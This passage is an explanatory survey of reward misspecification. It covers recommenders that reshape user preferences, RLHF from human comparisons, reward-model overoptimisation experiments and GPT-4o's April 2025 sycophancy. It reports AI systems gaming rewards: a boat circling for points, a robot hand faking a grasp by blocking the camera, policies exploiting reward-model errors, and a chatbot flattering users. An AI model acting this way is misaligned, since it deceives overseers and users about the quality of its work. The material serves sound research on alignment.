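| Those users had developed under the recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender looks better when judged by users' current preferences, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by their original ones. The penalty reduced the engagement score by about 30% but produced recommendations that suited users by all three standards. The results were similar when the recommender trained on an estimated model of the users.

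Deciding which preferences should count is harder. Someone who comes to love jazz after a good recommendation has changed too, and a strict penalty for departing from their original tastes would discourage that recommendation. Comparing users with people who got random recommendations allows for some natural change, but it still treats any further influence as suspect. The simulated users change according to rules that researchers chose, so these results show that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is in practice.

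### How far ahead deployed systems plan

One reply is that most deployed recommenders optimise over too short a period for this to be worthwhile. Maystre and colleagues note that earlier systems tended to optimise over a single viewing session or a short series of recommendations. One system discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.4 per step, so a reward three recommendations later counted for only 6.4% of an immediate one.

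YouTube's ranking system supports this reply, although its designers describe its goal as long-term satisfaction. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system estimates how much satisfaction will follow if a person clicks on a video, and subtracts what would follow if they left the page without clicking. When the researchers removed this subtraction, the measured benefit from the page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The system therefore looks beyond the next click. But it trains on records from the past few days, so it has no direct way to learn that a change in someone's tastes will increase their satisfaction next month. In the podcast example, it would keep the varied mix.

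Spotify's system credits a recommendation only for what the listener does with that show over the next 60 days. A recommendation gets no credit for making someone easier to please with other shows, which removes much of the incentive to reshape their general tastes. The system still rewards shows that create strong habits, and it can't distinguish a show people value from one they listen to compulsively.

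The reply is weaker for the company as a whole. Engineers try many versions of a recommender and keep those that do best in long experiments. If one version happens to change users in a way that increases their listening, the engineers may keep it. Krueger's warning about training procedures seems to apply here, because the long experiments can select for changes in users that no algorithm planned.

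There is evidence from real users that people change in response to what a system shows them, such as the ads blindness that Google measured. But that is a change in clicking habits, and Google responded by showing fewer adverts. The evidence for a recommender that benefits from changing people's preferences comes from simulations. Spotify's tests don't settle the matter, because they measured how much people listened, not whether their tastes had changed. A long holdout could help if Spotify also asked both groups what they wanted to hear, at the start and again after several months.

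## The simulated backflip: learning a reward from human comparisons

Spotify's recommender still learns from people's behavior, in this case how much they listen. In the second remedy, people judge the results directly. This approach grew out of research on reinforcement learning, which trains a program (called an agent) by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Someone has to write the rule that gives out the reward, and agents often earn it in ways the writer never intended.

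OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and keep hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

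Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which an agent collects on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Here the shaping reward changed the best strategy from finishing the race to going in circles. A longer horizon wouldn't have helped, because circling earns points for as long as the game lasts. But anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the problem.

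### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Six months later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a practical way to use such feedback. Agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so people can't score everything they do. The researchers had people judge less than 1% of an agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest. Earlier researchers had also trained agents on human ratings and rankings, but on much simpler tasks.

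The method repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulated world or a game.
2. The system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie or says that they can't tell.
3. The system adjusts the reward model so that the choices people have made so far become as likely as possible.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores.
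5. The policy's new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

To turn choices into rewards, the third step uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance of preferring clip 1 = e^(R1) ÷ (e^(R1) + e^(R2))

R1 and R2 are the total rewards the model gives the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the chance is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

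The system gives each prediction a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. Fitting the model means adjusting its settings to minimize the total penalty, so a surprising choice of clip 2 raises the reward for what happened in clip 2 and lowers it for what happened in clip 1.

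People also press the wrong key sometimes. If the model scores the better clip 10 points higher and the person picks the other one by mistake, the penalty is 10, equal to the total for 32 correct choices in the earlier example. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the penalty to about 3.

The researchers usually fitted three reward models to different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. To make good use of people's time, they asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This was only a rough guide to which questions were worth asking, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing clips at random.

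### What the comparisons taught

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of a robot's joints and speeds. Christiano and colleagues taught one to a simulated one-legged robot with 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. Meanwhile, the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced backflips, but much less elegant ones.

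| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips | 900 | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Staying level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of the game, but changes of background confused the agent |
| Eight standard robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
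| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Learned a lot in most games and matched or beat training on the game's score in some |

The standard tasks and games have a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to check its progress. In Enduro, where the goal is usually to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it earns few points, but people also rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to pass the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

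These tests are weaker evidence about goals that nobody can put into words, because the contractors' written instructions largely described the hidden reward. The instructions for Pong, a table-tennis game, said that it was good to knock the ball past the opponent and bad to let it past one's own paddle. The backflip is a better test, but the researchers judged those clips themselves, although DeepMind (2017) had presented the backflip as something a non-expert could teach. The human-feedback results on the standard tasks also come from a single training run per task.

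The method was cheap, however. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### A false grasp and endless rallies

One robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The person judging the clips couldn't see the depth of the scene and approved, so the reward model learned to score the appearance of a grasp. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

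The Pong failure had a different cause. To see what would happen, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, fitted a reward model to them, and never updated it. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept the ball in play for extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

In this experiment, a computer program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so no human error was involved. The likely explanation is that the reward model's early training clips contained many lost points and few won ones, because an untrained player often misses the ball but rarely gets it past the opponent. As the agent improved, it reached situations that these clips didn't cover, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

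Fresh comparisons can correct this kind of error. Suppose the outdated model gives a total reward of 2 to a clip of a safe rally and 1 to a clip in which the agent wins the point. It then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the rally. If the person instead prefers the clip with the winning shot, the penalty is 1.31, and the next fitting raises the reward for winning points. This correction requires the agent to win a point occasionally, so that there is such a clip to show.

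In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons before training and the rest as the agent learned. In the Atari games, they fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips didn't outweigh new ones.

More comparisons would not have fixed the false grasp. They bring the reward model closer to the person's judgement, but that judgement was wrong, and the person would have kept choosing the same clips. The white lines worked because they gave the person better information.

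Short clips can also mislead a careful judge. The contractors had instructions to judge only what they could see happen in the clip, and a two-second clip shows little of what follows. In CoastRunners, a clip of the boat hitting a target might look better than one of it crossing open water, even if only the second boat was on its way to the finish. The hindsight experiments described later address a similar problem in chatbots, where people rate advice before they know its consequences.

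### From backflips to summaries

Good summaries are also easier to recognise than to define. Researchers had often scored them with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much of a summary's wording matches one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human comparisons instead. The OpenAI researchers worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries.

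The researchers started with a language model that had learned to imitate these summaries. People read a post, compared two summaries of it and chose the better one. The reward model was a similar language model, altered to produce a single score for a whole summary. The researchers eventually collected 64,832 comparisons, in large batches, and retrained their models between batches. In an earlier project, the people making the comparisons had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this time the team trained people carefully and checked their work.

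Because the reward model is reliable only for summaries like those it has seen, Stiennon and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving too far from the original model:

final reward = reward model's score − β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

The two probabilities are the chances that the trained policy and the original model would write that exact summary. In the main runs, β was 0.05. If training makes a summary 20 times as likely, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 3.0, so the penalty is 0.05 × 3.0, or 0.15. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model.

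People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on human feedback, to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation, the rate was 43%. Part of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the rate for a larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, by about 5 percentage points, to around 65%. The models also summarised news articles well, although they were trained only on Reddit posts.

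The study didn't test what would have happened if people had spent the same time writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers couldn't afford to pay for as many written examples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the quality of the human work rather than from the use of comparisons.

### When the summaries got worse

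Stiennon and colleagues also tested how hard they could train on the reward model. They used an earlier version of it to train policies with stronger and weaker penalties, then asked people to compare the results with the Reddit authors' summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less and less. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

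One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-trained policy's summary began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a work password used much the same phrases. All the published examples contain a plea such as "pls halp", and most contain insults. The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about.

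In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of embarrassing stories whose authors weren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of the Reddit posts were about relationships, and their authors often wanted advice, so a question at the end would usually have been a sign of a good summary. The over-trained policy's pleas may have been an exaggeration of this feature.

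The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher roughly 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

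The learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, the formula it replaced. The researchers had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they scored summaries with ROUGE than when they used the reward model. ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved, agreeing with people about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models but only about 50% on those from the feedback model, which is no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with people 62% of the time on the feedback model's summaries. Its advantage was limited, though, and OpenAI researchers later measured how far training against a learned reward can go before quality falls.

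### What a choice between two answers leaves out

A choice shows which answer someone prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. If 99% of people prefer the corrected version in each case, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both corrections the same value, ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6 points.

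This matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others. In another of their examples, model A fixes a critical medical error in one answer, worth 100 points, and model B makes small improvements to two others, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two comparisons out of three, although A is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the best model.

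They therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Each took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model had an obvious advantage, because the second wasn't trained on any amounts. The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay them. But the result suggests that people can supply information about importance that choices leave out.

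People also disagree about which answer is better. The labellers in the summary study agreed with one another only about 72% of the time. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from AI models. The experts disagreed with each other on about half of the pairs. When the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

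Much of this disagreement averaged out, and the six models came out in the same order for both groups. A reward model learns from the individual judgements, so it may be more sensitive to who made them. Jha considers this likely but did not test it.

The usual formula assumes that everyone shares the same underlying preferences, as Liu and colleagues explain. Suppose that 60% of choices favour a formal answer and 40% a friendly one. The reward model then scores the formal answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 points. The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers formality or 60% of people always want formal answers and 40% always want friendly ones. A policy that only maximises this reward will give everyone the formal answer, so in the divided population the same 40% of people will never get the answer they want.

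*PEBS* (2026) reports that pooling people's choices produces a reward model that fits an average rater who matches no real one. Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not reveal the different types of rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify these types, and that identifying them requires people to rank at least three answers. Some preferences don't fit a single score. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality matters most in each comparison.

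One common correction gives each rater a reliability number, which multiplies the difference in reward between two answers. If the difference is 1 point, a rater with a reliability of 2 would choose the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 would do so 62% of the time. This helps with careless raters, but if the reward favours formal answers, it would treat someone who consistently wants friendly ones as unreliable.

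Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide whose preferences to estimate. They could aim for the average, for a particular group or for each user separately. In the divided population, the average produces formal answers for everyone, while a separate reward for each user would give the 40% the friendly answers they want.

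## OpenAI's gold-model experiment: how far a reward model can be optimised

In the summary study, training on a reward model first improved the summaries and then made them worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, training past the point where a higher proxy score brings a lower true score. To stop in time, a developer needs to know where that point lies and what changes it, which requires measuring true quality at many stages of many training runs. Human judgements are too expensive for this. Neighbouring stages differ only slightly and people often disagree about which answer is better, so each comparison needs many judgements.

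Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgements by using a model instead. The OpenAI researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, built for InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT), and treated the scores of this "gold model" as the truth. For each pair of answers, they recorded the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

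These smaller models are the proxies. Like an ordinary reward model trained on human choices, they learn only from which answer won each comparison, without access to the gold scores. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and used the gold model to check how good the answers really were. Producing a gold score takes only computing time, so they could check as often as they liked. They set the scale so that the average answer before optimisation scored zero.

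They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged: it writes n answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases the final answers differ from what the original policy would usually write, and the KL divergence measures by how much. For best-of-n sampling there is a simple formula:

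KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve if we plot it against d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The number a measures how fast the answers improve at first, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

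Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5.

| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling with ten answers per prompt delivers 72% of the greatest possible gain. Going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 makes the result slightly worse, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling is therefore fairly safe in practice, mainly because generating more answers takes so much computation.

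Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way. Its gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is about 1.8, at a d of about 4.5. The score returns to zero at a d of about 12.2, 2.7 times the value at the peak. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose all its gains by about step 2,700. Meanwhile the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will think the training is going well.

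Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. The curve for reinforcement learning is less exact. It is infinitely steep at the start, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

A similar decline occurs in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true score and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. These methods still optimise a proxy, because people's choices are a limited sample of what they want.

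Nathan Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised policy still gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts. The policy has become better at earning the score, but the score no longer matches what people want. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

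Gao and colleagues link the two parts of the curve to forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, random errors in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but if those errors were normally distributed, the gold score would never fall. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal form. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the length at which people stop finding them useful.

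### What moves the peak

As the proxy's number of parameters grew, b shrank steadily, so the answers' gold scores reached a higher peak before declining. In the best-of-n example, halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 would double the peak gold score from 1.25 to 2.5. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with the proxy's size. This suggests that a larger proxy helps mainly because its scores stay more accurate on unusual answers.

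More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold-model scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not seem to find the proxy's errors sooner. It gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. The comparison covers only two sizes, which makes it thin evidence for today's much more capable models. The researchers also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

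### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. They proved that the gain in true quality over the original policy cannot exceed a ceiling:

ceiling = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are admissible for a given prompt.

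The best of N random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers. In the theoretical model, the answers' qualities are independent, so the comparisons provide no information about answers outside the set. Even perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than picking the best of 2M answers. A KL limit of K similarly allows roughly a choice of the best of e^K answers, and the tighter of the two limits determines the highest average quality achievable.

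Suppose every answer is admissible, so p = 1, and K is large enough not to matter. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(600,001) is 13.30, and the ceiling is √26.6, or 5.16 standard deviations. With 600,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 14.00 and the ceiling is 5.29. Doubling the data raises the ceiling by 2.6%, and a five-hundredfold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises it by only 37%.

The formula also implies a limit on how far to train. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above 13.3 cannot raise the ceiling, but it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so adding more data to an already large dataset should hardly change it.

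Real reward models do generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the theory needed a test. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the best gold score each could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for a linear fit in M.

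The plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so we can't tell from these data which form is better for the smallest proxy. The predicted form fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. When the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels, the fits became slightly looser, at around 95%. Under either logarithmic form, each doubling of the data adds a small and roughly constant amount, or less.

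Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an existing policy, never trained a new one, and took all their comparisons from the gold model. They leave training and human judges to future work. They added data by adding new prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of collecting more comparisons per prompt.

### Why a KL penalty is a weak safeguard

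The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, as in the summary study. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement and kept it closer to the original model, but at any given distance the answers were no better than without the penalty. The proxy score at that distance was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold model's score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

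A penalty also relies on a policy having to change a lot to collect a large false reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this fails if the reward model's errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, in which very large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Suppose the original policy has a 1/x² chance of writing an answer that the proxy overrates by more than x points. A new policy could give one of these overrated answers with probability 10/x and otherwise behave exactly as before. This adds about 10 points or more to its average proxy score, whatever x is. The table compares the KL divergence in this case with that in a light-tailed case, where the probability of such an answer is e^(−x).

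| Error exploited (x) | Share of answers that exploit it | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 points | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can make the KL penalty arbitrarily small by using rarer and larger errors. Its average proxy score still rises by 10 points, though at least 99% of its answers are unchanged and the rest need not be any good. With light-tailed errors, the same 10-point rise requires a KL divergence of about 10 each time.

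The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more often produce other policies. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and scores for random strings of text were also mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A deliberate search for overrated text found little to exploit. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.

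However, the theory's reassuring result requires the reward model's errors to be independent of true quality as well as light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are independent. A reward model that overrates length will make its largest errors on bloated answers, which are bad partly because they are long. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured can therefore happen even when the errors are light-tailed.

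A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by putting an upper limit on the reward, which Facebook's ranking score lacked.

### Asking several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a group of them should be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using groups of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They again used a gold model to score the results, and they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

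The way the scores are combined can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose all five models give one answer 2 points, while four give another answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 9. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6 to 2, even though four of the five models rate it lower. If the lowest score is used instead, the first answer ranks higher, by 2 to 1. It also ranks higher if half of the variance is subtracted from the average, because the models' disagreement lowers the second answer's score to −2.5 while the first stays at 2.

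Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with either cautious rule, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Simple averaging still failed when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it with no notable loss of quality. Without the group, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and this also limited the improvement.

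*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) used real human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Reward models usually start as copies of one language model, so they share whatever it learned from its original training text. To vary this starting point, the researchers trained five language models from scratch and built reward models on each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet two built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

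This diversity helped when reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries. According to a larger reward model, summaries picked using a group with different origins beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a group with a shared origin and an average of 85.3% for single models.

But some errors were common to every member. The policy trained to be a helpful assistant came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because a summary that states less is less likely to contain an error.

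Taking the lowest of five scores can't prevent this, because all five are too high. The five models' scores tend to differ on borderline answers, where caution is useful, but they can all be wrong in the same way on answers unlike any in the training data. Their similarity can then be mistaken for a sign that they are reliable. The problem was probably easier in Coste and colleagues' experiment, where a gold model supplied the labels, than it is when people supply them.

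### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Another repair is to keep retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with the simulated robots. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a and b stay the same across rounds, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. In the example above, with b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the second round adds 1.2 points, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.5.

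Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and found a similar pattern. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds of relabelling it stayed positive even past that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

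The results depended heavily on how the rounds were run. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of this advantage came from having more data, since sampling from all rounds while keeping the total constant worked less well. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was safest, because a policy that had already overoptimised rarely recovered with further training, even with a better reward model. However, restarting discards whatever the policy had learned.

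Repeatedly retraining a reward model also takes a lot of resources. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an update that takes fewer resources and needs no new labels. The reward model receives the policy's internal activity along with its answers, and only a small part of the reward model is retrained at each step. This raised the policy's win rate by 5.2–8.0% on a standard test of chat answers. But the update learns from pairs that the reward model itself ranked, with its highest-scoring answer as the winner, so the new data can't correct a wrong ranking.

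### Mistakes that people make too

These gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and assume that the gold model is right. They therefore leave out what Gao and colleagues call a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A gold model trained on the human judge's choices would also give this a high score, so it would count as a success in the experiment.

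The same is true if people prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. A proxy that copies the gold model perfectly will show no overoptimisation, while the policy learns to sound confident about everything. Larger proxies, more comparisons, ensembles and relabelling would not correct this.

The experiments may also understate the ordinary kind of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies from the same family of language models, and warn that related models may share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their usual judge had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models. When they replaced it with a separate language model, more of the trained policies turned out to have got worse.

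### Reward models beside checkers and written criteria

Reward models remain in use, for instance in Meta's chat characters, but developers now combine them with other kinds of reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, for example by testing whether a model's sum of the primes below 20 is 77, or by running a piece of code to see if it gives the right output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the policy for passing such checks. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* contrasts these tasks with a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge the answer's clarity and completeness. The lecture adds that this sharp distinction is mainly for teaching, and that training in practice mixes several kinds of reward.

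Checkers are harder to game with tone or formatting, but they are still proxies. Wang and colleagues note that checkers reward the final answer regardless of how the policy reached it.

For tasks without a checkable answer, many developers use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using them to extend RLVR beyond mathematics and code. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, 2 for asking the patient's age and 1 for plain language. A language model marks each item, and an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 6 points out of 8. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. One study covered by the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) found that combining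 rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but a judge model still assigns the score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method relies heavily on the quality of that judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that rubric judges are often imprecise and stay the same throughout training, so a policy can learn to exploit them just as it exploits a reward model.

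Written feedback may make the judge harder to exploit. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety. An expert wrote detailed comments on a sample of the outputs, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a weaker model to grade as the expert did. This improved the models as much as direct expert grading, with a third as many expert reviews for the stories and a tenth as many for the research plans.

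The expert's comments were more useful for training the story grader than its numerical scores. When Ye and Benton trained the grader on the scores alone, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps in every round, even though the grader had as many examples. A grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. In the comments, the expert explained which features of a story earned its score. The expert in both tasks was a stronger AI model, though, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with people, and it can't reveal errors in the expert's own judgements.

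Developers can also turn a reward model into written criteria. In a method OpenAI describes, a language model proposes rubrics, and training favours those whose results most closely match those of a reward model built from users' preferences. Such a rubric will tend to copy the reward model's biases, but a person can read it and notice a criterion that rewards the wrong thing, which is much harder to do from a single score.

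## GPT-4o in April 2025: when user ratings and return visits both favoured flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. People in OpenAI's tests liked the new version and came back to it more often, but it flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after the launch. The update showed what happens when the people who supply the ratings reward the wrong thing, which experiments with gold models can't show.

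Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, that besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### A new reward signal from users

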